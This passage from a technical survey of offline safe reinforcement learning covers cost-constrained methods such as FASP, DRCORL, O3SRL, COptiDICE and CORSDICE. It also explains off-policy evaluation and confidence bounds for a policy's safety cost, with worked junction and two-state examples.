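CPQ did less well in later comparisons. In Wang and Zhang's tests, it stayed within the limit on all nine driving tasks, but its normalised reward was negative on each, meaning that its return was below the worst reference return. It exceeded the limit on four of the eight robot tasks, reaching 13.7 times the limit on one. Both outcomes are plausible when a critic acts as a filter, because the result depends on which actions it marks.

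### Two newer forms of pessimism

*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) generates unsafe and unlogged examples and trains both critics to rate them poorly. The method, FASP, scores each recorded step by the largest discounted cost in the next H steps of its episode. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a threshold of 0.5, a step counts as unsafe if a cost of 1 follows within 13 steps. The label therefore depends on what the behaviour policy did next, so a harmless action is labelled unsafe if the logged driver made an unrelated mistake ten steps later.

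A generative network, trained on the log and these scores, then produces new pairs of states and actions. FASP keeps those that a classifier labels unsafe. To obtain pairs unlike those in the log, it has the network generate pairs with scores and remaining costs outside the log's range, and keeps those that the network reconstructs poorly. Training requires the average cost value of all these pairs to be at least a threshold ε_cost, and their average reward value to be at most a second threshold.

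The printed equations also use ε_cost as the actor's cost limit, so a generated pair whose cost rises exactly to the threshold would still satisfy that limit. CPQ's target, by comparison, is 50% above the threshold. The requirement also applies to an average, so some dangerous pairs can keep low estimates if others have very high ones. Tao and colleagues report competitive rewards and better safety than earlier methods on the DSRL benchmark.

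DRCORL, by Guo and colleagues, combines a penalty for straying from the dataset with an upper bound on cost. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic actions step by step, first learns to imitate the behaviour policy. The final policy is a much simpler network that runs quickly, and training penalises it for choosing actions that are unlikely under the diffusion model. DRCORL computes the upper bound from several cost critics, using the same mean-plus-margin formula as CAL. The penalty makes this bound more reliable, because critics are more likely to agree on a wrong value far from their training data than close to it.

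DRCORL decides what to train next by comparing the bound with the budget. It trains only to increase reward when the bound is well below the budget, and only to reduce cost when the bound is well above it. In between, it combines the two updates, and if they conflict, it removes from each the part that works against the other. An underestimated cost would therefore make it train for reward when it should reduce cost.

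DRCORL also raises the cost values of every action that the learned policy proposes, whether or not the log contains it. Xu and colleagues had rejected this approach because it penalises well-supported actions too. On four running tasks with a cost limit of 10, DRCORL's costs were still between 0 and 0.89 times the limit, and its normalised rewards were between 0.68 and 0.88. CPQ exceeded the limit on one of the four tasks and earned almost no reward on another. The main ablations vary the cost limit and the strength of the diffusion penalty, so they do not show how much the upper bound contributes.

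### A bandit instead of repeated evaluation

Multiplier methods need a new cost estimate whenever the policy changes. The algorithm of Le, Voloshin and Yue therefore runs a separate offline evaluation in every round. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) argues that these evaluations are unstable and that their errors can build up over the rounds. Its method, O3SRL, chooses the multiplier λ from a few fixed values and needs no separate cost estimate.

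For each λ, the method gives every recorded step the combined reward

r − λ [ c − (1 − γ) d ],

where d is the cost budget. The value of a policy under this reward is its return minus λ times its excess over the budget. If the policy is over budget, a large λ gives a lower value than a small one, and if it is under budget, the order reverses. A bandit algorithm, which learns from repeated choices among a few options, gradually favours the λ with the lowest value. In the main experiments it has five values between 0 and 5 to choose from, and it updates their probabilities after every ten training steps.

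The bandit still needs the combined value for the λ it has just tried, and the theorem assumes that this value is correct on average. If the underlying learner overestimates the value of an action that is not in the log, the assumption fails and the bandit can settle on the wrong λ. O3SRL removes a separate source of error, but it does not add information to the log.

An engineer also has to match the range of λ to the scale of the rewards. Chemingui and colleagues argue that an upper limit on λ loses nothing, because λ = 1 would serve as well as the ideal positive value. The junction, where the ideal λ is 13.33, is a counterexample. At λ = 5, going fast scores 10 − 5 × 0.3 = 8.5 and going slow scores 6, so the agent always goes fast and exceeds the budget of 0.2.

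With a strict cost limit of 5 per episode, O3SRL was the only one of nine methods whose average cost was within the limit on all eight robot tasks. FISOR, which aims for no violations, exceeded it on two. However, on a task with a running drone, one of O3SRL's three training runs must have produced a policy with about twice the allowed cost. The mean cost over the three runs was 0.68 of the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.18, and three non-negative numbers can have that mean and spread only if two are close to zero and the third is about 2.04.

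When the cost limit rose from 5 to 40, O3SRL mostly used the extra allowance. On a task where a ball circles a track, its normalised reward rose from 0.62 to 0.76 and its cost rose from 0.3 to about 26.

### Correcting how often the policy visits each state

As with a replay buffer, the mix of states in the log can distort the total cost. Suppose the environment has two states, A and B, and each step in B has a cost of 1, while steps in A have none. In A, the agent can stay or cross to B, and from B it always returns to A. The behaviour policy crosses once in every nine steps in A, so 90% of the data is from A and 10% from B. The learned policy always crosses, so it spends half its time in each state.

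The learned policy's average cost per step is therefore 0.5, but correcting only for its actions gives an estimate of 0.1. Importance sampling over actions gives crossing a weight of 1 ÷ (1/9) = 9 and staying a weight of 0, so the average weight of the records from A is still 1. The records from B also have a weight of 1, because both policies act the same way there. So state B still makes up 10% of the weighted data, and the estimate is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

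With γ = 0.99, the estimated average of 0.1 corresponds to an expected discounted cost of 10, and the true average of 0.5 to about 50. Under a budget of 20, the policy appears to use half the budget, but its true cost is about 2.5 times the budget.

The full correction divides the two visit distributions:

w(s, a) = d^π(s, a) / d^D(s, a),

where d^π is the learned policy's visit distribution and d^D is that of the dataset. The weight for B is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, and the estimate is 0.1 × 5 × 1 = 0.5, which is correct.

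The learner does not know d^π in advance, but it can use the fact that visits must balance. The share of time in a state has to equal the share that flows into it:

d(s′) = (1 − γ) p₀(s′) + γ Σ d(s, a) T(s′ | s, a),

where p₀ is the distribution of starting states and T gives the transition probabilities. With γ close to 1, the starting state hardly matters. If the agent always crossed and spent 90% of its time in A, then 90% would flow into B at every step, yet B has only 10%. The two sides balance only at 50% each.

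### COptiDICE

Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *COptiDICE*, search directly for the visit distribution with the highest reward that satisfies this balance and the cost budget. A penalty of strength α keeps the distribution close to the data. The problem has one multiplier, λ, for the budget and another, ν(s), for the balance in each state. If the penalty grows with ½(w − 1)², the best weights have a simple form:

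w(s, a) = max{ 0, 1 + e(s, a) / α }, with e(s, a) = r − λc + γ E[ν(s′)] − ν(s).

Training adjusts the values ν(s) until the flows balance and updates λ from the weighted average cost. The reward, the cost estimate and the multiplier are parts of one convex problem, whereas an actor-critic method has to train separate networks that depend on one another. Every weight applies to a recorded step, so the method never uses the value of an action missing from the dataset. At the end, a policy network is trained to imitate the weighted data.

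With finite data, the weights and the cost estimate still contain errors, and Lee and colleagues found that enforcing the cost limit with the plain estimate could lead to severe violations. COptiDICE therefore reweights the records to make the estimated cost as high as possible, while keeping the KL divergence from the original data at most ε and the visits balanced. The resulting cost is the upper bound used to adjust the multiplier.

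For example, suppose every record is a one-step episode from the same state, all weights are 1, and 10% of the records have a cost of 1. With ε = 0.01, the share of costly records can rise to about 14.5%, which raises the estimate from 0.10 to about 0.145. A larger ε makes the bound more conservative.

This search holds the weights w fixed, so it protects against an unlucky sample of records but not against weights that describe the wrong visits. In the two-state example, if the weights had corrected only the actions, increasing the costly share of the data from 10% to 14.5% would still leave the estimate far below 0.5. A related method, CoinDICE, also optimises the weights and can choose ε to give a stated confidence level for large datasets. COptiDICE leaves out that step to save computation, so its ε is an adjustable safety margin without a known confidence level.

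### Why the faster variant loses the state correction

Later methods changed COptiDICE's training rule and earned much more reward in large tasks without a budget. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2025) proves that SemiDICE, a basic version of this change, corrects only the choice of action.

A change in ν(s) affects the weights of actions taken in s, through −ν(s), and those of actions that lead to s, through γν(s′). Together, these effects connect the flow out of a state with the flow into it. SemiDICE ignores the effect on earlier states, as ordinary Q-learning does when it treats its target as fixed. Setting the remaining derivative to zero gives

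Σ π_b(a | s) w(s, a) = 1 in every state s.

The action weights of 9 and 0 satisfy this condition in state A. The condition makes w(s, a) π_b(a | s) a valid policy but leaves each state's share of the data unchanged. In the example, the full weights would instead average 5/9 in A and 5 in B.

The change also explains some of the improvement in reward. With the full correction, every record from some states can have a weight of zero, which leaves the learner with no examples of what to do there. SemiDICE gives at least one logged action in each state a positive weight, so its policy can be good even though the same weights are useless for estimating the policy's cost.

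A designer could easily overlook the problem, because the formula for updating λ looks the same in both methods. When Kim and colleagues combined SemiDICE with that formula, the resulting algorithm completely failed to satisfy the cost constraints. Two related algorithms have similar problems. The weights in f-DVL are generally a constant multiple of the action correction, and those in ODICE generally match neither correction. Kim and colleagues also compared the methods on 300 small random problems, each with 30 states and four actions. Only the original full correction and their own repair satisfied the balance condition.

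### The repair in CORSDICE

CORSDICE, the constrained method of Kim and colleagues, keeps SemiDICE's action weights and learns a separate weight w(s) for each state. The state weights have to satisfy

w(s′) d^D(s′) = (1 − γ) p₀(s′) + γ Σ w(s) w(a | s) d^D(s, a) T(s′ | s, a).

In the example, the weighted shares of A and B must be equal and add up to 1, so w(A) = 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and w(B) = 0.5/0.1 = 5. Multiplying the state and action weights then gives the correct cost of 0.5.

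These equations have only one solution, but solving them directly requires the transition probabilities. CORSDICE turns them into an optimisation problem that it can solve from samples. The problem contains a convex function of an average, and applying the function to single samples instead biases the estimate. For example, the values 0 and 2 have a mean of 1, whose square is 1, but the average of their squares is 2. An additional network therefore learns the average first.

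Training alternates between improving the action weights for the reward r − λc, updating the state weights, and using the corrected cost to adjust λ. A policy network then learns to imitate the logged actions, each weighted by its action weight.

Kim and colleagues measured the accuracy of the correction on three robot tasks without safety costs. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the estimated discounted return for policies that SemiDICE learned. DualDICE and IHOPE are earlier methods for estimating visit weights.

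| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action weights only | 90.6 | 87.6 | 111.6 |
| Action and state weights, as in CORSDICE | 20.7 | 26.4 | 9.2 |
| DualDICE | 58.1 | 162.8 | 20.5 |
| IHOPE | 78.6 | 57.9 | 90.0 |

The state weights reduced the error in reward estimates by 70% to 92%, but these figures don't distinguish overestimates from underestimates. The same weights apply to costs, so cost estimates should also improve, though rare costs are harder to estimate. If B made up 0.1% of 10,000 records, its weight would be 500 and the whole cost estimate would depend on ten records. If the log contained no records of B, reweighting could not account for it.

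The cost estimate also describes the policy implied by the weights, while the agent executes a network that imitates that policy. In a second version, D-CORSDICE, a diffusion model proposes up to 128 actions and the agent takes the one with the highest value for the penalised reward. This selection happens after the cost is estimated and changes the executed policy again.

### Benchmark costs against their limits

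Kim and colleagues used 38 DSRL tasks for the main comparison, with three cost limits each. The table gives average normalised reward, followed by average cost as a fraction of the limit. "Safe imitation" copies only the episodes within the limit.

| Task group | Safe imitation | COptiDICE | CORSDICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium, 21 tasks | 0.35 / 0.68 | 0.48 / 1.78 | 0.40 / 0.71 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym, 8 tasks | 0.49 / 0.84 | 0.59 / 1.47 | 0.54 / 0.77 |
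| MetaDrive driving, 9 tasks | 0.45 / 0.18 | 0.73 / 1.58 | 0.62 / 0.85 |

CORSDICE kept its average cost within the limit on all 38 tasks, safe imitation on 30, and COptiDICE on 13. The paper describes COptiDICE without its upper bound on cost, so the comparison may not test the bound.

Several of the newer methods also have results on the same eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks. The next table again gives reward, then cost as a fraction of the limit, which is 10 for MoViL and 5 for the others. The CPQ figures come from Chemingui and colleagues.

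| Task | CPQ | O3SRL | D-CORSDICE | MoViL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, run | 0.09 / 2.20 | 0.25 / 0.00 | 0.24 / 0.00 | 0.30 / 0.00 |
| Car, run | 0.93 / 0.20 | 0.96 / 0.02 | 0.93 / 0.57 | 0.95 / 0.00 |
| Drone, run | 0.29 / 2.35 | 0.32 / 0.68 | 0.55 / 0.32 | 0.57 / 0.00 |
| Ant, run | 0.03 / 0.05 | 0.33 / 0.14 | 0.63 / 0.84 | 0.61 / 0.06 |
| Ball, circle | 0.56 / 1.11 | 0.62 / 0.06 | 0.40 / 0.26 | 0.59 / 0.01 |
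| Car, circle | 0.71 / 0.00 | 0.66 / 0.11 | 0.21 / 0.68 | 0.67 / 0.11 |
| Drone, circle | −0.21 / 0.70 | 0.49 / 0.23 | 0.43 / 0.00 | 0.47 / 0.05 |
| Ant, circle | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.48 / 0.00 | 0.34 / 0.23 | 0.34 / 0.06 |

The three newer methods stayed within their limits on average, and none earned the most reward on every task. Small differences between the columns mean little, because results for the same method vary widely between studies. For example, with the car on the circular track, CPQ had zero cost in this table, but in Wang and Zhang's tests its cost was 4.48 times their higher limit.

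The CORSDICE results also depend on information that an offline learner lacks. Kim and colleagues tried several values of α for each task, ran the finished policies in the simulator, and reported the one with the highest return among those whose measured cost was within the limit. The other methods had the same tuning budget, so comparing CORSDICE with them is reasonable, but the table does not show that a safe policy could have been chosen using the log alone.

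Choosing by measured cost can also make an unsafe method look safe. Suppose five settings all produce policies whose true cost is 5% above the limit, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the limit. There is then an 84% chance that at least one policy appears to be within the limit. An engineer who has only the log cannot make these measurements and has to choose among the five policies by their estimated costs.

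## Estimating a policy's cost before it is deployed

Once training ends, the candidate policy is fixed, and so is its expected cost, though the engineer doesn't know it. Off-policy evaluation estimates this cost from data logged from other policies, so nobody has to run the candidate while its safety is in doubt. The engineer also needs a margin of error, because the decision to deploy depends on whether the cost is within the budget.

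### Importance sampling

Importance sampling, which can correct two-step targets in training, can also estimate the candidate's whole cost. It weights each logged cost by π(a) / b(a), the candidate's probability of the action divided by the behaviour policy's. The average over the log is then

Σ b(a) · [ π(a) / b(a) ] · c(a) = Σ π(a) c(a).

The behaviour policy's probabilities cancel, leaving the candidate's expected cost. At the junction, "fast" has a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, which scales the behaviour policy's expected cost of 0.06 to the candidate's 0.24. The method requires the behaviour policy's probabilities, and that policy must have some chance of taking every action the candidate might take.

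If an episode contains several decisions, their weights multiply. Suppose the car passes ten junctions and drives on after any collision, so the candidate's expected cost is 2.4. An episode with ten fast choices has a weight of 4^10 = 1,048,576. The candidate produces such an episode about once in nine episodes, and the logged policy about once in ten million.

The estimate is right on average over many possible logs, but it can be far off for a single log. The car goes fast at seven or more junctions in 88% of the candidate's episodes, yet a log of 1,000 episodes has a 42% chance of containing no such episode. In logs with no such episode, the estimated cost averages 0.21, so the candidate would appear to use about a tenth of a budget of 2 while actually exceeding it. The average weight gives some warning, because it is about 0.12 in these logs when it should be close to 1.

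Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, describe two standard improvements. One, per-decision weighting, multiplies each cost only by the weights of the actions up to that point, because later actions cannot affect it. For the first junction's cost, this reduces the variance of a single episode's estimate from about 39,000 to 0.90. The tenth junction's cost is still multiplied by all ten weights, so the variance of its estimate remains about 39,000.

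Weighted importance sampling divides the ordinary estimate by the average weight. Suppose that by chance only 180 of 1,000 cars in the log went fast at a single junction, and 54 of them collided. The ordinary estimate is 54 × 4 / 1,000 = 0.216. Dividing by the average weight, 0.925, gives 0.234, which is closer to 0.24. The division lowers the variance but introduces a bias, which disappears as the log grows.

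### Fitted Q evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation, which Le and colleagues used inside their offline algorithm, doesn't multiply weights or need the behaviour policy's probabilities. It applies the expected SARSA update to the whole log at once. It starts with a cost value of zero everywhere, computes a target for every record, fits a new Q_c to these targets by regression, and repeats with recomputed targets. Finally, it averages Q_c over the starting states and the candidate's actions there.

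The method only has to learn the cost of going fast at each of the ten junctions. A log of 1,000 episodes contains about 200 examples per junction, enough to estimate the total of 2.4 with a standard error of about 0.08. This estimate assumes that the recorded state contains everything relevant to future costs and that Q_c has a separate entry for each junction.

A neural network or linear model shares parameters between states, so the method also needs Bellman completeness. This means that if the model can represent some Q_c, it can also represent the targets computed from it. Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan explain in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) that this condition keeps approximation errors from multiplying from one stage to the next. A larger model does not guarantee completeness, because each added function creates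 new targets that the model must also represent.

### When the regression diverges

The regression can fail even if the log covers every state the candidate visits and the model can represent the correct answer. Suppose the candidate starts in state A, moves to state B and stays there, and no step has any cost. The model has one parameter w and estimates the cost as w in A and 2w in B, so w = 0 is exactly right. With γ = 0.9, the target in both states is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w.

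The new parameter would have to be 1.8w to match the target in A and 0.9w to match it in B. If 90% of the records come from A, least-squares regression gives 1.52w. The parameter grows by about half each round, from 1 to about 67 after ten rounds. If it starts at −1, it reaches about −67, so a divergent regression can make a policy look safer or more dangerous than it is. More records in the same proportions would not help, because this example contains no random error.

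In *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting*, van der Laan and Kallus (2025) attribute the problem with fitted Q-evaluation to two steps that measure errors over different states. The target calculation shrinks errors averaged over the states the candidate policy visits, while the regression minimises errors averaged over the states in the log. They correct this by weighting each record in the regression by the ratio of the candidate's visit distribution to the log's, leaving the targets unchanged.

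In the example, the candidate spends 10% of its discounted time in A and 90% in B, so the records from A get a weight of 1/9 and those from B a weight of 9. The regression now gives 0.92w, so the parameter shrinks towards zero. Van der Laan and Kallus prove that, with exact weights and a suitable model, each round multiplies the distance from the final answer by at most √γ. The final answer may still be inaccurate if the model cannot represent the true cost value. At γ = 0.98, the bound allows an error about 100 times that of the model's best approximation. The proof also requires a convex class of models, which excludes ordinary neural networks.

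The first tests of the repair used exact weights. In a classic seven-state problem in which every reward is zero, standard fitted Q evaluation converged slowly or diverged as the logged policy became less like the target policy, while the weighted version remained stable. Further tests used random problems with 100 states and a linear model that contained the correct value function but was not Bellman complete. The standard method diverged at high discount factors, and the weights prevented this.

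In a third experiment, the method had to learn the weights. The task was balancing a pole on a moving cart, with γ = 0.98 and 25,000 logged steps in each of 50 datasets. Weighting reduced the mean absolute error from 6.000 to 5.148 and gave the better estimate in 44 datasets. The reward formula allows a discounted return of at most 150, so both errors are a few per cent of that maximum. The logged and target policies were fairly similar, which may explain the modest improvement. All three experiments estimated reward rather than cost, and an absolute error does not show whether a method tends to estimate too low.

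Van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, developed the procedure that learns the weights. It starts with equal weights, calculates where the weighted records would lead after one step of the target policy, mixes in the starting states and fits new weights to the result. If the log doesn't cover some of the target policy's behaviour, a variant counts only what happens before the first uncovered action. This gives a lower bound, which is cautious for non-negative rewards but unsafe for costs because it omits any that come later. An engineer could add the largest possible cost for the missing visits. If 10% of the discounted visits are missing, each step costs at most 1 and γ = 0.99, the addition is 0.1 × 1/(1 − 0.99) = 10.

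Tkachuk and colleagues use a different kind of information. Their method needs complete episodes, a known behaviour policy, and features from which a linear model can represent the value function of every policy. The number of episodes it requires grows with

C⁵ H⁷ d³ / ε²,

where C measures how well the log covers other policies, H is the number of steps, d the number of features and ε the permitted error. With C = 2, H = 10, d = 5 and ε = 0.1, this is 4 × 10¹² before constants and logarithms. The theorem establishes that the number of episodes need not grow with the number of states, but it is no guide to the size of a practical log.

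### Doubly robust estimation

Doubly robust estimation starts from a critic's prediction and uses importance sampling to correct its errors. Jiang and Li extended the method from single decisions to whole episodes. Written for costs, their estimate from step t onwards is

V_t = V̂(s_t) + ρ_t [ c_t + γ V_{t+1} − Q̂(s_t, a_t) ],

where Q̂ is the critic's estimate, V̂ is its average over the candidate's actions and ρ_t is the weight of the recorded action.

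Suppose the critic's cost for going fast at the junction is 0.10 instead of 0.30. The critic alone would give an estimate of 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08 for the candidate's cost. On average, the logged fast actions cost 0.20 more than predicted, so the correction is 0.2 × 4 × 0.20 = 0.16, and the corrected estimate is 0.08 + 0.16 = 0.24.

If the weights are also wrong, their error multiplies the critic's error rather than adding to it. Suppose the engineer believes the logged policy went fast 25% of the time, which lowers the weight for "fast" from 4 to 3.2. The doubly robust estimate is then 0.208. Its error of −0.032 is the critic's error of −0.16 multiplied by the 20% error in the weight. Importance sampling alone would give 0.192, just below the budget of 0.2. Van der Laan and Kallus prove a similar product rule for estimates that combine a critic with visit weights, so the estimate is correct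 on average if either part is exact.

An accurate critic also reduces the variance, but only the part that comes from the logged policy's choice of action. Jiang and Li point out that the variance can stay large if the environment is random, which is a serious limitation for rare accidents. At the junction, a perfect critic lowers the variance from 0.90 to 0.67. If going fast caused a collision only once in 1,000 times, a perfect critic would lower the variance by less than 0.1%.

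### Upper bounds on the cost

To approve a policy with, say, 95% confidence, an engineer needs an upper bound that falls below the true cost in at most 5% of possible logs. Hoeffding's inequality provides one for independent episodes whose weighted costs lie within a known range:

upper bound = average + range × √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ),

where n is the number of episodes and δ the permitted chance of error. Consider a safer candidate that goes fast half the time and costs 0.15. Its weighted costs are 0 or 2.5. With 1,000 logged episodes and an estimate of exactly 0.15, the upper bound is 0.247, so the engineer would reject the policy even though it meets the budget of 0.2.

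With many decisions, the largest possible weight makes this range enormous. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021) recounts how Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) capped the weighted returns to deal with this. A cap can only lower an average, so a lower bound on the capped return is also a lower bound on the true return. A safety cost needs an upper bound, so capping it directly is unsafe. In the original example, capping each weighted cost at 1 reduces the estimate from 0.24 to 0.06, which understates the cost. An engineer can instead estimate the probability of no collision, which is 0.76. Capping those weighted values at 1 reduces the estimate to 0.34, which gives a valid but loose upper bound of 0.66 on the cost, before any allowance for sampling error.

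Bounds of this kind can require a lot of data. *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) reports that the 2015 lower bound stayed close to zero in its tests and that a tight bound can take 10 million episodes. Later methods get tighter bounds by making assumptions about the value function. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020), for example, assumes that the true value function belongs to the class of functions it searches, and the stated confidence does not apply if that assumption is false.

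Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use a one-sided Student's t-test on the weighted costs:

upper bound = average + t × σ / √n,

where σ is the standard deviation of the weighted costs and t is about 1.65 for 95% confidence and a large log. For the candidate that costs 0.15, this gives 0.181, so the policy passes.

The t-test assumes that the average is roughly normally distributed, but heavy weights can make that assumption badly wrong. In the 42% of ten-junction logs without an episode of seven or more fast choices, the estimate averages 0.21 and the test's upper bound is typically about 0.34. The true cost is 2.4, so the 95% bound fails in at least 42% of logs. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) explains that the standard deviation comes from the same weighted data, so a log that lacks the important episodes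 understates both the cost and its uncertainty.

### Testing the winner of a search

These bounds apply to a candidate chosen without looking at the test data. Suppose an engineer uses one log to compare 20 candidates, each with a true cost of 0.24, and every estimate has a standard error of 0.03. If the errors are independent, the lowest estimate averages 0.184, and there is an 85% chance that at least one candidate appears to meet the budget of 0.2. The same selection effect lowers a critic's estimates.

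A new log removes this bias, and the winner's average estimate on it is again 0.24. With 1,000 new episodes, the policy would pass the t-test less than once in 500 times. Jiang and Li state the general rule that the candidate must not depend on the records used to evaluate it. The engineer may train the policy and the critic on the same data, but the final estimate needs separate data. Splitting a log in half makes the standard error about 40% larger.

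Haroon and Fleming measured a similar effect when certifying training data. A simple estimate of the chance that a certified selection contained too many unsafe episodes averaged 0.04, but the actual frequency was 0.43. A selection is certified only when its labelled sample looks clean, so the certified selections include those with misleadingly clean samples.

Splitting the data into training and test sets is not enough if the algorithm reuses the test set. Berducci and Grosu train a policy on one part of the log and test it on the other. If it fails, they train it further and test it again on the same data, for up to L rounds. They adjust the confidence level for the number of separate costs, but not for the number of rounds. If 20 unsafe policies were tested independently, each with a 5% chance of wrongly passing, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed. Successive versions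 of a policy resemble one another, so the real figure is probably lower, but it can exceed 5%. Their proof also treats the old policy's cost as exact, although the algorithm estimates it.

In a cart-pole task, the algorithm prevented the large swings in cost that ordinary policy-gradient training showed at a high learning rate. At a suitable learning rate, it learned more slowly than ordinary training. It kept the old policy whenever there was too little data to approve a new one.

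An engineer can make repeated tests valid by dividing the permitted error among them. For 20 tests and an overall limit of 5%, each test gets 0.25%, which widens the t-test's margin by about 70%. *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (2026) uses this approach to obtain upper bounds that hold simultaneously for all its candidates, even if their errors are correlated. According to the paper, a weighted estimator needs its own valid simultaneous bound. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models by first selecting a single candidate and then computing an upper bound for it with either Hoeffding's inequality or the t-test.

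In small problems, a bound can cover every possible policy. With 100 states and four actions there are 4^100 deterministic policies, but Hoeffding's margin grows only with the square root of the logarithm of that number, so it is about seven times as wide as for a single policy. *Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) avoids counting policies by bounding errors in quantities that don't depend on the policy. The bound then holds for any policy an engineer chooses after seeing the data, provided the data cover the relevant states and actions well enough.

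### How many test runs are enough

Running the candidate policy in a simulator or a controlled trial avoids the importance weights and most of the assumptions that off-policy estimates need. However, a record without failures proves little. A policy that fails in 1% of episodes has a 4.9% chance of completing 300 independent episodes without a failure, so after 300 such episodes the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is still about 1%.

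| Failure rate to rule out at 95% confidence | Failure-free episodes required |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

Establishing the 1% limit takes about 473 episodes if one of them fails, compared with 299 if none do. Even when failures are rare, the average cost can be high if a single failure can incur a very large cost. With a failure rate of 1% and a cost of up to 1,000 per failure, the expected cost could be 10.

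Haroon and Fleming tested their finished policies in this way, running each for 2,000 new episodes. Their upper bound on the mean cost depends on the largest possible cost, which they set at 1,000 because episodes last up to 1,000 steps. At 90% confidence, the term containing this maximum adds about 71 to the bound after 100 episodes and 3.5 after 2,000. Even a policy that never incurred a cost therefore could not be certified as meeting a budget of 25 after 100 episodes.

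With 2,000 episodes, the policies from all five training runs passed on 10 of 15 tasks. On one task where a car had to press buttons, the mean cost was 18.4 and every run was within the budget of 25, but the upper bound was 26.1, so the task did not pass. On another task, the policies from three runs had costs between 4.7 and 7.3, while the other two had costs of 27.6 and 59.1. Statistics about the training data explained only about a tenth of such differences, so finding the bad policies required running each one.

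### Collecting test data more safely

A trial can execute a behaviour policy that takes the most informative actions more often than the candidate does, and use importance sampling to correct for the difference. This can reduce the number of episodes needed, but the informative actions may be the dangerous ones. At the junction, always going fast lowers the variance of the cost estimate from 0.18 to 0.13 but raises the expected cost of each test episode from 0.24 to 0.30.

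*Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Liu and Zhang, 2024) introduces SCOPE, a method that looks for the behaviour policy that gives the lowest-variance estimate while keeping expected cost to at most (1 + ε) times the candidate's. It works backwards from the last step and applies the limit in every state. With ε = 0, the expected cost of collecting the data is no higher than that of running the candidate. Chen and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average and has no more variance than one obtained by running the candidate directly.

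ε was 0 in the SCOPE experiments. In grid worlds with 1,000 and 27,000 states, SCOPE's average cost per episode was 0.86 and 0.85 times that of running the candidate. ODI, an earlier method that minimises variance without a safety limit, cost about 1.6 times as much. The next table gives the total cost each method incurred on simulated robots to match the accuracy of 1,000 direct test episodes, with the cost of one such episode set to 1.

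| Task | Direct trial | ODI | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,000 | 1,136 | 746 |
| Hopper | 1,000 | 824 | 552 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 1,000 | 1,014 | 681 |
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 | 615 | 425 |
| Walker | 1,000 | 1,031 | 694 |

The savings of 25% to 57% apply to estimates of the candidate's reward. For estimates of its cost, the limit can rule out any improvement over running the candidate itself. At the junction with ε = 0, the behaviour policy may go fast at most 80% of the time, and the best choice under that limit is to run the candidate. SCOPE may also leave out actions whose expected future reward is zero, since they cannot affect the reward estimate. If such an action carries a risk of collision, a cost estimate from the same data would be too low.

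The theorem assumes exact cost values, but SCOPE estimates them from an existing log. If the log leads SCOPE to underestimate the danger, a trial designed to check the candidate's safety can itself be unsafe. Chen and colleagues recommend a direct trial when the log is very small.

### After a change to the executed policy

Any change to the executed policy requires a new cost estimate. If engineers make the junction policy always take its most probable action, it goes fast every time and its cost rises from 0.24 to 0.30, although the network has not changed. If they instead keep the original policy and add an override that blocks nine in ten fast actions, the cost falls to 0.024.

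Evaluators can often reuse the log. Going fast has an importance weight of 1 / 0.2 = 5 under the deterministic policy and 0.08 / 0.2 = 0.4 with the override, and these weights give the correct costs. Reweighting fails if the override introduces an action that the log lacks, such as an emergency stop. It also fails for a deterministic policy with continuous actions, because a logged steering angle will almost never match the policy's angle exactly. Fitted Q evaluation can still produce an estimate in that case, but it relies on the model generalising from nearby angles.

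Some overrides depend on past events, such as the permanent switch to a fallback in the proof of *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. To estimate the cost of a policy combined with such an override, an engineer has to include in the state whether the switch has happened and anything else that triggers it, such as the cost already incurred. In a direct trial, the 300 clean episodes from before a change count towards the new total only if the engineer can show that the change would have left every action in them, and its probability, the same.
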